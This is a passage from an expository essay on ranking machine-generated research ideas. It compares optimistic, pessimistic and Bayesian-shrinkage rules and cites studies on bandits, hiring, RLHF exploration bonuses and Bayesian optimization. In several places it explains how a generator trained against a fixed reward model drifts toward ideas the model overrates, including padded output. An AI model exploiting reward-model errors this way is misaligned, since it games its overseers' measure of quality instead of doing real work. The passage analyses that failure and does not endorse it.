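The formula gives a weaker guarantee for short programs. For the margins to hold throughout 1,000 rounds with ten options, a has to be about 2.5, and the bound on average regret is then about 1, which is as large as regret can be. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.04. A website that tests headlines on visitors can run that many rounds, but the bound is useless to a laboratory that can run only thirty experiments. UCB usually does much better than its worst case, but for small programs the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

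The number of options, K, is also a problem when a language model writes the list. In the earlier example of one good option and ten poor rivals, an optimistic designer using the same margins would need about 17 results on each rival before all ten ranked below the good option. That is roughly 160 trials, each with a loss of 0.25. The model would add rivals faster than anyone could rule them out, so optimism is practical only if a result on one idea also narrows the margins on similar ideas.

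Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of a margin. For each idea, the designer draws one value at random from those consistent with the data, weighted by plausibility, and then picks the idea with the highest draw. Poorly understood ideas have wide ranges of plausible values, so they sometimes win. If the estimates for ideas A, B and C follow bell curves with the margins in the earlier table as standard deviations, Thompson sampling picks B 44% of the time, C 31% and A 25%. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the choice settles on one idea. The randomness helps a laboratory that starts several experiments at once, because separate draws can pick different ideas, while the simple UCB rule keeps picking the same idea until a result arrives.

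### What a trial of idea C is worth

The value of trying an uncertain idea depends on how many choices remain. Suppose a funder has ten rounds and can support either research direction B or C in each. B is certain to be worth 0.65. C is equally likely to be worth 0.80 or 0.30, and one trial reveals which.

Supporting B throughout earns 6.5. Trying C first earns 0.55 on average in that round. Afterwards the funder keeps the better direction, which is C at 0.80 half the time and B at 0.65 the other half, for an average of 0.725. The total is

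0.55 + 9 × 0.725 = 7.075

Trying C earns the funder 0.10 less than supporting B in the first round and 0.075 more in each later one, so it is the better choice if there are at least three rounds. With two rounds, the funder earns 1.275 by trying C and 1.30 by supporting B. With one round left, the funder earns 0.55 from C and 0.65 from B.

The basic UCB rule doesn't include this calculation. It ranks C first because of C's upper bound of 0.80, whether ten rounds remain or one. A designer who knows when the program ends should therefore reduce the bonus as the end approaches.

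The example also assumes that a single trial reveals what C is worth, but research results are seldom that clear. Suppose each project in direction C either succeeds or fails, with a success rate of either 0.80 or 0.30. One success then raises C's expected value only to 0.66, barely above B's. A funder who tries C once and commits to the better-looking direction for the other nine rounds gets 6.47 on average, slightly less than by never trying C. A funder who can reconsider after every project does better. The best possible plan, which drops C if its first project fails, averages 6.72. Exploring still helps, but noisy results remove more than half of the gain.

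### When no result comes back

A designer who never sees results is always in the position of the funder with one round left. On fixed data, optimism does even worse than the plain-estimate rule. In the example with ten poor rivals, the plain-estimate rule picks the good option when every rival has failed its trial. Optimism never picks it, because even a rival that failed has an upper bound of 1.74, while the good option's is 0.67.

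Training a generator this way repeats the mistake many times. Suppose a developer adds the bonus to the scores of a fixed reward model and trains the generator on the sum. The generator writes more ideas like C, but nobody carries them out, so the count behind C's score stays at four and the bonus never shrinks. Further training moves the generator toward ideas on which the reward model has the least data, where its overestimates are also likely to be largest. The bonus is worth adding for the information gained by testing uncertain ideas, and the developer gets none of that information here.

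Results don't help either if the scorer doesn't use them. AutoDiscovery is a system that searches a dataset for surprising findings. A language model proposes a hypothesis and rates how likely it is, then the system tests the hypothesis by running code on the data. The reward is how much the model's rating changes once it has the result. The system uses a version of UCB to choose which branch of the search to extend. But the model isn't shown earlier findings when it gives each initial rating, so a hypothesis that nearly restates an old discovery can earn the full reward again.

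In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts judged that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 supposedly surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its rating reduced the number of surprises by 37%. Using these better-informed ratings as the reward did not by itself produce more real surprises. The yield of real surprises rose, by about 31%, only when the researchers also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled and prioritize those least like anything already tested.

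### A field comparison in hiring

The fullest comparison of optimistic and ordinary predictive scorers on real decisions comes from recruitment. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) examines 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire. The paper examines whom two algorithms would have interviewed instead.

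Both algorithms started from the same model, which the researchers trained on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to estimate an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The predictive algorithm ranked applicants by that estimate. The UCB algorithm added 1.96 times a bonus for an unusual combination of characteristics. The bonus has nearly the same formula as the margin that Jin and colleagues subtract, applied to how far an applicant's characteristics are from the average. The researchers ran both algorithms on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, retraining them after every 100 applicants.

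The outcome is hard to judge because nobody knows whether the applicants the recruiters turned away would have been hired. Economists call this the selective-labels problem, and Li, Raymond and Bergman approached it in three ways.

First, they looked only at applicants the company had interviewed. Applicants with high scores from either algorithm were hired at higher rates, while scores from a model of the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. Where the two algorithms disagreed, the hiring rates of the applicants each one scored higher did not differ significantly.

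Second, they estimated results for everyone the algorithms would have picked, by giving more weight to interviewed applicants whose kind recruiters rarely chose. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of some kind, each one interviewed counts as twenty. The estimate is valid only if recruiters did not act on relevant information missing from the data. That is plausible here because they worked from online forms and never met the applicants.

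The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. The third method was to study applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired.

The table shows the hiring yields (the share of interviews that lead to a hire) and the makeup of the group each method selected. The yields for the two algorithms are estimates from the second method.

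| Who chooses the interviewees | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |
| Predictive algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |

Over those sixteen months, the UCB algorithm's hiring yield was five points lower than the predictive algorithm's. The researchers suggest that the UCB algorithm accepted some weaker candidates to learn, especially early on. It also had less chance to learn than in real use, because the researchers could update it only with outcomes for people the recruiters had also interviewed. If it picked fifty theater majors and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. The better evidence for optimism is how much the selection changed for a moderate loss in yield. Compared with the recruiters' selections, the predictive algorithm cut the share of Black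 and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the UCB algorithm more than doubled it without any quota.

Li, Raymond and Bergman mention research funding as a similar problem to hiring, and part of the analogy holds. A reward model trained on past papers, like a hiring model trained on past interviews, may favor whatever did well before, and a bonus for unfamiliarity can counteract this with a moderate loss of expected reward. But the bonus depends on which features the model has. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. This happened because the algorithm now gave larger bonuses to Asian applicants with less common schooling or work histories. Similarly, a reward model whose features mostly reflect an idea's vocabulary would give its bonus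 to unusual wording.

The analogy fails in two places. First, a company finds out fairly soon whether an interview led to a hire, and this one held 2,275 interviews during the test period. A research idea can take a year to carry out, and a funder may see only a handful of results in that time. Second, nobody wrote the applications to please this algorithm, which was run on old records, and an unusual résumé usually belongs to a person with an unusual background. A generator trained on the score plus the bonus is directly rewarded for producing whatever looks unusual, including nonsense.

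### Exploratory bonuses for language models

For language models, optimism suits a training loop that keeps collecting new judgments. In each round, developers fit a reward model to the preferences gathered so far, train the generator against it with a KL penalty, and have people compare pairs of new outputs to provide data for the next round. Without an optimism bonus, the loop explores only through randomness in the generator's sampling, so it may never find a good output that the generator rarely produces.

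Measuring the uncertainty of every output is expensive for large models. Several groups have therefore tried to put the optimism into the training of the reward model, which then minimizes

misfit to the recorded preferences − κ × highest penalized score any generator could reach

Here "penalized" means the average score minus the KL penalty, and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Among reward models that fit the preferences about equally well, this formula should favor the one that predicts the highest scores for untested outputs.

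Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, a paper accepted at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, prove that it doesn't work. With the ordinary KL penalty, the bonus has no effect on the generator at all. The reason goes back to the fact that comparisons determine only differences between scores. For any generator, the scores that would make it the best response are

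τ × log(new probability / starting probability) + c

where c can be any number, and the highest penalized score is then exactly c. The reward model can therefore earn the bonus by raising every score equally, which changes neither the fit to the preferences nor the generator.

With some other measures of drift, such as the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction and the Hellinger distance, the bonus is largest when the new generator matches the starting one. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration, but in these cases it pulls the generator back toward outputs that the starting model already favors.

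The experimental results are consistent with the proof. A Mistral model trained with the ordinary KL penalty and the bonus exactly as the theory defines it beat its starting version in 78.42% of comparisons, the same to two decimal places as with no bonus. The methods that earlier groups implemented depart from the theory through various approximations, and these do encourage exploration.

Li, Oh and Li's replacement can take many forms. With the ordinary KL penalty, the simplest form lowers the new generator's probability for outputs drawn from the starting model, which leaves more probability for outputs that the starting model rarely writes. In practice, they lower the probability only for the output that lost each comparison, so that good outputs don't become less likely too.

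On ordinary chat prompts the gains were small. The Mistral model's win rate rose from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%, depending on the form of the bonus, and a Llama model's rose from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%. Another reward model judged the responses. The gains were larger on problems chosen to need exploration. The researchers took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed about 5,000 that a Qwen model could solve within two attempts, and trained the model on the rest, using a program to check its answers. Within 16 attempts, the model solved an average of 56.9% of the problems in three test sets without a bonus and about 62% with one.

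This supports optimism where good outputs are rare and someone checks them. For research ideas, the bonus would have the same mismatch as the KL penalty, because it depends on how rarely the starting generator writes an idea, not on whether testing the idea would improve the reward model.

### Discovery systems that test what they choose

Bayesian optimization is a standard method engineers and chemists use to choose experiments under uncertainty. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. A model called the surrogate predicts how each candidate would perform and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score for choosing the next experiment. The researchers run that experiment, update the surrogate with the result, and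 repeat.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates perform similarly. Its uncertainty is small near tested candidates and grows with distance from them, so one result narrows the margins on all the ideas near it, as optimism requires when the list is long. The acquisition function is often UCB, the predicted value plus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation. Expected improvement is also common. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. *Designing Biological Sequences via Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports that UCB and the plain estimate both performed well at choosing sequences to test.

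Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, applied this loop to research ideas written by a language model. Their system tried to improve on the best published methods for three problems in AI, one of which was detecting machine-written text. A second language model served as the surrogate. It read the record of earlier findings and gave each new idea scores from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and exploration value. The system then selected the idea with the highest

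w₁ × usefulness + w₂ × quality + κ × exploration value

and a coding agent implemented it, ran the experiment and added the result to the record. The system produced about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 of them, and made 21 advances. It beat the best human-designed method on all three problems.

Weng and colleagues call their selection rule UCB, but its last term is a language model's score for how much an idea is worth exploring. In a true upper confidence bound, the margin shrinks by a known amount with every result. In their rule, it shrinks only if the model happens to give lower exploration scores to ideas like those already tested, so the regret argument doesn't apply. The 21 advances are evidence for the whole loop, including the 1,100 experiments, but they don't show how much the exploration term contributed.

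Two papers from 2026 make that comparison, using Gaussian processes as surrogates. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that trains a small neural network. The surrogate scored the proposals, and the system tested the best ones with five-minute training runs. Ranking by the plain estimate did about as well as the other rules at first but stopped improving sooner. Expected improvement finished ahead of it, and UCB finished best. The researchers attribute UCB's result to its testing types of programs for which the surrogate's predictions were uncertain. But on a molecule-design task with a small search budget, a simple average of two predicted objectives beat a more elaborate rule that takes uncertainty into account.

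Yu and Song's team also prove a regret bound with three terms for their version of UCB. The first covers errors in the surrogate and shrinks as results accumulate. The second covers the chance that the system fails to sample the candidate with the highest upper bound. The third is the gap between the best possible idea and the best one the language model can propose. Neither optimism nor more experiments on proposed ideas can close that gap, because UCB only chooses among ideas the model has already proposed.

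The second comparison, *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from the bonus. It minimized five mathematical test functions, with 100 evaluations for each.

| Rule for choosing the next test | Final score | Average number of tests to reach a set target |
|---|---|---|
| Best past results only, no surrogate | 0.333 | 38.6 |
| Plain estimate | 0.177 | 16.3 |
| UCB, constant bonus | 0.176 | 21.2 |
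| UCB, shrinking bonus | 0.174 | 19.9 |
| Expected improvement | 0.205 | 16.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.210 | 24.6 |

The standard errors are about 0.05, so the differences among the plain estimate and the two UCB rules are within noise. The plain estimate also reached the target with fewer tests than either UCB rule. Nearly all of the improvement came from using a surrogate that learned from results.

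The surrogate's uncertainty estimates were also too low. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 43% of the time, rather than the expected 68% or so. The UCB rules therefore added too small a bonus for uncertainty, which may partly explain why their choices were so similar to those of the plain estimate.

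## The case for the plain estimate, and why no rule wins everywhere

An optimistic bonus helps by improving later choices, and a pessimistic penalty protects against the worst case. A designer who will make one final choice and cares only about its expected outcome needs neither.

The argument comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing how good ideas of this kind tend to be, and updates it with data about a particular idea. The result is the posterior, the distribution of that idea's value given the data. The plain estimate here is the posterior mean, the average of that distribution.

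### Why the margin drops out

Let m(i) be the posterior mean of idea i. If the designer picks idea i, its true value averages m(i), given everything in the data. That is simply the definition of a posterior mean. The idea with the highest m(i) is therefore the best pick on average, and choosing at random can't beat it, because a mixture of several means never exceeds the largest of them. The same pick also has the lowest average regret:

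average regret from choosing i = average value of the best idea − m(i)

The first term is the same whatever the designer chooses, so only m(i) matters, and the width of the posterior plays no part. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a doctoral thesis on choosing from large catalogs, Aouali (2026) states the result for rules that learn from a fixed record and notes that it applies to every competing rule, including pessimistic ones.

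The proof requires three conditions. The prior must match the population the ideas come from. There must be no later choices, since otherwise the information from trying an uncertain idea has a value of its own. And value must count linearly, so that a funder is indifferent between a certain 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1. The standard of success matters too. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, prefer the plain estimate to pessimism because they judge a method by its average performance over many problems, while most proofs in favor of pessimism are about performance on the worst problem.

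### The optimizer's curse

A raw score isn't a posterior mean, and ranking by raw scores favors options whose scores luck has inflated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to be 0.85 lower than estimated. With thirty options, the expected shortfall is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

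The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) A generator that writes hundreds of variations on one theme is probably close to the first case, where the curse is stronger.

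The remedy is to rank by posterior means, which requires shrinking each raw estimate toward the prior mean. When both the errors and the true values follow bell curves, the formula is

shrunk estimate = (n × raw estimate + v × prior mean) / (n + v)

Here n is again the number of results behind the estimate, and v is the number of results that would carry as much weight as the prior. v equals the variance of a single result divided by the variance of true values across ideas. If ideas differ little in value, v is large and it takes many results to outweigh the prior.

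Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment because the posterior mean already accounts for all the data, including the data that made this idea the winner. Given those data, the expected true value of the winner equals the value the designer reported.

If every idea has the same amount of data and the same prior mean, shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing the ranking. Adding or subtracting an equal margin wouldn't change it either, so all three rules would pick the same idea. Shrinkage affects the choice only when some ideas have more data than others or come from groups with different prior means.

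The prior can come from data. In a hierarchical analysis, the statistician estimates the prior mean and spread from the whole collection of options, then uses them to correct the estimate for each option. *The Optimizer's Curse* uses this approach, as does a paper from a year later that one of its writers recalls in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). For research ideas, one would find out how a few hundred comparable ideas turned out, including the failures, and use their average as the starting guess for the next idea.

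### When shrinkage looks like pessimism

Ideas A, B and C from earlier have raw estimates of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.55, based on 100, 25 and 4 results. The table shows their shrunk estimates for three possible prior means, with the prior given the same weight as ten results.

| Prior mean | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.37 | A |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 | C |

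With a prior mean of 0.30, C loses 0.18 and A only 0.03, so the ranking is the same as under pessimism, even though the designer has not deducted a margin for uncertainty. With a prior mean of 0.60, C's score goes up, because its raw estimate is below what ideas of this kind are usually worth and four results are weak evidence that C is an exception. At 0.75, the ranking is the same as under optimism, with C first. A overtakes B when the prior mean is below about 0.51, and C overtakes B when it is above about 0.72.

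Most ideas that a language model writes are probably mediocre, so a sound prior mean will often be low, and a Bayesian will often agree with a pessimist. They still disagree about ideas with almost no data. The pessimist subtracts a margin that grows without limit as n approaches zero, so such an idea ranks last. Shrinkage only pulls an estimate toward the prior mean, so the Bayesian ranks an untested idea above a well-studied one that has proved to be below average.

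### What a penalty can cost

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that even a cautious designer should not use lower bounds if the aim is to limit regret. In a version of their example, one idea is certain to be worth 0.51, and nine others each have a posterior mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A pessimist who deducts two standard deviations gives the nine a lower bound of 0.50 and picks the certain idea, although each of the nine has a 97% chance of being better. The best of the nine will be worth about 0.85 on average, so the pessimist gives up about 0.34, compared with 0.15 for someone who picks any of the nine.

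Well-understood ideas have a limited downside and a limited upside, and regret includes the missed upside. Petrik and colleagues study high-confidence regret, the level that regret exceeds only 10% of the time in their experiments. In simulations with 4 to 50 features and up to 100 options, the plain estimate clearly outperformed a published lower-bound method, and no size of penalty they tried reversed the result. Their own method, which picks among several options at random to hedge against a large regret, did better than both. They accept that a lower bound is right for a different goal, keeping the value of the chosen option from being very low. A funder who would be ruined by a worthless project has that goal, unlike one who worries about missing a breakthrough.

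The KL penalty is a separate reason to use the plain estimate when the designer trains a generator instead of picking one idea. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that training on unadjusted estimates gives guarantees that depend on the amount of data in the same way as those for optimism online and pessimism offline. If scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is the weight on the KL penalty, the best generator raises or lowers an idea's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). Training therefore can't reduce any idea's probability to zero, so the generator keeps exploring without a bonus, and the same bound limits how much it can favor an overrated idea.

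However, the proven bounds become very loose as τ shrinks. The online bound includes a factor of e^(1/τ), and the offline bound includes a factor of at least e^(2/τ). At τ = 1, these are 2.7 and 7.4, but at τ = 0.1 they are about 22,000 and 485 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The simulations used only online learning, with τ = 1 and six options, and even there the plain estimate had slightly higher regret than optimism. These results are good evidence for using the plain estimate when the penalty keeps the generator very close to its starting point, but such a generator will seldom write anything it wouldn't have written without the optimization.

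### The pessimist's reply

A pessimist can accept the Bayesian proof but reject its premise, because nobody has a reliable prior for the value of an unfamiliar research idea, and a neural network's uncertainty about such an idea is hard to measure. If the prior or the uncertainty estimate is wrong, the shrunk estimate is wrong too.

The table shows how much value a wrong prior mean might lose. If the designer assumes a prior mean of 0.75 when the correct figure is 0.30, they pick C, which is worth 0.37 on average, instead of A, which is worth 0.59, and lose 0.22. The opposite mistake leads them to pick A when C is better, which loses only 0.06. On these numbers, it is much safer to assume too low a prior mean than too high a one.

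Aouali acknowledges that there is no formal guarantee for a prior that doesn't match reality, but an experiment built from a million movie ratings gives some evidence that an approximate prior can be good enough. Aouali learned a rough prior by sorting the movies into five clusters, so that a rating for one movie also informed the estimates for similar ones. Ranking by these estimates beat several standard methods, even though the data wasn't built with clusters. But the rewards were simulated, and the comparison didn't include a lower-bound rule.

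Pessimism needs no prior, and it guarantees regret of at most twice the margin on the best idea as long as every idea's true value lies within its margin. This guarantee also depends on uncertainty estimates, so a badly calibrated network undermines it too. But margins that are wide enough are easier to get than a prior that is about right. The drawback is that wider margins strengthen the preference for familiar ideas. I think that tradeoff is reasonable for a designer who has no idea what untested ideas are usually worth, but not for one who has a good record of how such ideas turned out.

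### A tie in the worst case

The worst-case argument for pessimism is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues hold the number of results for each option fixed and ask how large each rule's regret can get over all possible true values. This worst-case regret depends on the option with the fewest results. If that option has n results, no rule can guarantee regret below some constant times 1/√n.

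Every rule of the form "estimate + a/√n" comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as the adjustment a/√n, whether positive or negative, is no larger than an ordinary confidence margin. Statisticians call such a rule minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. Pessimism, optimism and the plain estimate all qualify, as does a rule that is pessimistic about some options and optimistic about others.

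The rules tie because the least-studied idea might be the best on the list or nearly worthless, and the data can't be used to tell which. Pessimism does badly if that idea is the best, and optimism does badly if it is nearly worthless. The pessimist's guarantee still holds, but it is weak if the best idea has the widest margin of error.

The tie means little for research ideas. With three options, the upper bound that Xiao's team proves falls below 1, the full length of the scale, only when each option has roughly 300 results.

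Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't produce an overall winner either. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with the same two options, where option 1 is better in the first problem and option 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that leans toward option 1 does very well on the first problem and correspondingly badly on the second. For any rule, there is some problem on which its regret is many times that of another minimax-optimal rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the data accumulate. This is less serious than it sounds, because both regrets are shrinking. On the mirror-image pair, the plain estimate has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule, since it leans toward neither option.

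### Which data suit which rule

The rules do differ once some ideas have much more data than others. Let gap(i) be the amount by which idea i falls short of the best idea, and let w(i) be its margin. Apart from a small term for the chance that a margin fails, Xiao and colleagues prove that

pessimism: regret ≤ gap(i) + 2 × w(i)

optimism: regret ≤ gap(i) + 2 × (widest margin among ideas worse than i)

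plain estimate: regret ≤ gap(i) + w(i) + (widest margin among ideas worse than i)

Each line is true for every idea i on the list, so the idea that gives the smallest total sets the bound.

Pessimism needs only one good idea that is well sampled. Optimism does well if every idea worse than some good idea is well sampled. The good idea itself needs no data, because optimism rules out the worse ones. The bound for the plain estimate is small only when a good idea and every idea worse than it are well sampled.

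That is consistent with the Bayesian result because the two concern different estimates. Xiao's team rank options by raw averages, which are not corrected for the optimizer's curse. A designer who shrinks the averages toward a low prior mean gets much of pessimism's protection against lucky results without subtracting a margin.

In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when 30% of the data was on either the best option or the tenth best, and the rest was spread evenly. Optimism did best when there was hardly any data on the top option, or on the top ten, and the rest was spread evenly over the other options.

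### If coverage were random

Optimism's condition is stricter, since it involves every bad idea and pessimism's involves only one good one. Xiao and colleagues turn this into a probability. Suppose that out of k options, a random set of m have unlimited data and the others have one result each. Then pessimism has a lower regret bound than optimism with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

If five of ten options are well sampled, there are 252 equally likely sets, so the probability is at least 1 − 1/252, or 99.6%. The one exception is the set of the five worst options.

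For example, if ten ideas are numbered from best to worst and 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 are well sampled, pessimism is guaranteed to do about as well as idea 2, the best of the well-sampled ideas. Optimism can rule out ideas 9 and 10 but not idea 8, which is poorly sampled, so it is guaranteed only to do about as well as idea 8. Averaged over all 252 possible sets of five well-sampled ideas, the guaranteed rank is about 1.8 for pessimism and 9.2 for optimism.

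Comparing these guarantees exaggerates the difference, because an optimist won't usually end up with the worst of the poorly sampled ideas. Xiao's team therefore also simulated the actual regret, giving plenty of data to either half or a quarter of the options. With two options, pessimism and optimism were each better about half the time. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules quickly approached 100%.

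They also propose a standard of success that pessimism meets and the other rules don't. They compare a rule's regret with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when you already know which option is best. That difficulty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of results for the best option, and pessimism's regret always stays within a logarithmic factor of it. The other rules fail, for example, when the best option has a huge number of results and a rival that is worse by 0.1 has only one. The plain estimate then picks the rival at least 46% of the time, however much data the better option has, and optimism picks it at least half the time.

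This standard justifies pessimism partly by construction, because it allows a large regret whenever the best option has little data, which is when pessimism does badly. Anyone using an idea generator to find good untried ideas would want to count those failures.

### What the research literature has sampled

Whether pessimism or optimism suits research therefore depends partly on which ideas people have already tried. The literature may have sampled good ideas heavily, because researchers follow up what works and drop what doesn't. A productive method collects thousands of papers, while a poor one disappears after two or three. The good options then have plenty of data and the bad ones very little, as pessimism requires. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025), this is also arguably the weakest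 assumption under which anyone can learn the best policy from fixed data, since the data only has to cover what one optimal policy would do.

The other possibility is that researchers have thoroughly studied the mediocre ideas while good ones went untried, perhaps because the good ones required a rare combination of expertise or an instrument that few laboratories own. That helps optimism only if the bad ideas are well sampled too. A language model can write any number of bad ideas that nobody has tested because nobody thought them worth testing. Failed projects also often go unpublished, so a dead end that ten groups have explored can look untouched in the training data, and an optimistic rule would send an eleventh group there. Optimism's condition is more likely to hold for a short list from which experts have already removed the hopeless proposals.

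People choose what to study because they expect it to work, so the amount of data on an idea is related to its value. Random coverage leaves out this relation. If people's judgment is good, well-sampled ideas are better than they would be under random coverage, and pessimism is even safer than the 99.6% figure suggests. If people follow fashion or use whatever dataset is convenient, the relation could be weak or even negative.

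Coverage also comes in groups, such as whole fields. Suppose five of the ten ideas are in computer science and five are in soil chemistry, and the reward model was trained on only one field. Then there are only two possible sets of covered ideas, instead of 252. If the five best ideas are all in the same field, there may be an even chance that this is the field with no data, and then optimism has the better bound.

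A bandit's good option also gives the same expected reward on its thousandth trial as on its first, whereas a good research idea loses most of its value once someone has carried it out. The research equivalent of a well-sampled good option is a new variation on a productive theme, and variations may be worth less as more of them are tried. Pessimism does well only if the next paper on a popular method is nearly as valuable as the best idea on the list.

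A designer with a firm view about how little-studied ideas turn out can express it through the prior mean, without adding a margin. The prior mean for these ideas should be low if they have usually disappointed the people who tried them, and high if they have usually done better than expected. Ranking by the shrunk estimate then takes that view into account.

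## Whether results come back: which setting today's idea generators are in

Optimism helps only if later results correct the reward model's scores, and pessimism is most useful when nothing will correct them. The choice therefore depends first on whether the reward model receives any measurement of true value before the designer chooses the next ideas. If so, it also depends on how many rounds remain, where a round means choosing some ideas, carrying them out, and updating the reward model with the results.

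When an idea generator trains against a fixed reward model, no results come back, so its setting is offline for the choice between optimism and pessimism. This is true even if the training is online in the sense used by researchers who train language models. They call training online when the generator writes fresh outputs as it learns, as many idea generators do, and offline when it learns from a stored set of outputs.

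### Why scoring more ideas adds no data

A fixed reward model's score for an idea x, written r̂(x), depends only on the text of the idea, the training data D, and accidents of training such as the network's random starting weights. Computing the score therefore adds nothing to what the data already imply about the idea's true value, v(x):

P(v(x) given D and r̂(x)) = P(v(x) given D)

This is why, in the earlier example, the count behind idea C's score stayed at four however many similar ideas the generator wrote.

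Researchers can find errors in the reward model by reading the ideas it scores highest, for example when one of them is a page of padding. But finding an error corrects the reward model only if someone then changes it. And while reading can show that an idea is broken, someone has to carry out a sound idea to learn how it turns out.

The training algorithm doesn't determine whether true results come back either. Li, Oh and Li's exploratory bonus helped on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers and returned a true result for each sample. If a developer ran the same algorithm on research ideas with a fixed reward model instead of the checking program, no sample would return a true result.

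Developers also use the word "exploration" for settings that make the generator's output more varied. One is the temperature, which controls how evenly the generator spreads probability across possible next words. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at the normal temperature of 1, they have 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. Another is an entropy bonus, an extra reward during training for keeping the probabilities spread out.

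These settings help training find high-scoring ideas and keep it from settling too early on one template. However, they don't account for how much data the reward model has about an idea, and they don't make the model's scores more accurate. If the reward model overrates some kind of idea, a more varied search will probably find those overrated ideas sooner.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

Idea generators are improved through two loops that run at very different speeds. In the inner loop, the generator writes ideas, the fixed reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator. This can repeat thousands of times in a few days. In the outer loop, people or machines carry out some of the ideas, the developers retrain the reward model on the results, and the inner loop starts again. Only the outer loop provides the rounds that optimism needs. In the earlier ten-round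 example, trying the uncertain direction was worthwhile only with at least three rounds left, even though a single trial settled its value.

How long a round takes depends on the measure of value. Anthropic has built AI agents that try to correct one kind of misbehavior at a time in a language model. Each agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checks the result on safety benchmarks, and tries again. That allows up to 48 training runs a day per GPU, which is plenty for an optimistic rule if the benchmarks fairly measure what the developers want.

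Citations are at the other extreme, because they accumulate slowly. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) counted citations in March 2026 and used only papers published by December 2024, because newer papers hadn't had enough time to be cited. If carrying out and publishing an idea takes a year and the citations need another 14 months, one round takes more than two years, and ten rounds take more than twenty. A developer could use a quicker measure, such as whether a first small experiment worked, but would need evidence that it predicts citations.

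### Three idea generators with fixed reward models

Three systems from 2026 show how developers currently train idea generators. Two of them learned from citations and the third from individual researchers' ratings.

Tong and colleagues used their 720,341 citation pairs to train a judge by reinforcement learning. The judge takes the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The best version, with 30 billion parameters, was correct on 82.7% of 1,000 held-out pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, was correct on 81.6%.

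To train the generator, Tong's team used a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters and an accuracy of 77.3%. The generator reads a recent, highly cited paper and writes a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas in the group, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight ideas requires 28 comparisons.

Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are. Training still works, because it depends only on which ideas beat the group's average. But the developers can't use the average reward to detect progress or overoptimization. A narrow win also earns the same reward as an obvious one.

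Three language models compared ideas in pairs, and a majority vote decided which idea had more potential impact. The larger of two trained generators beat its untrained version in 81.5% of pairs, and the smaller one beat its untrained version in 76.5%. The larger one also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against ideas from the three judges themselves, up from 30.3% before training.

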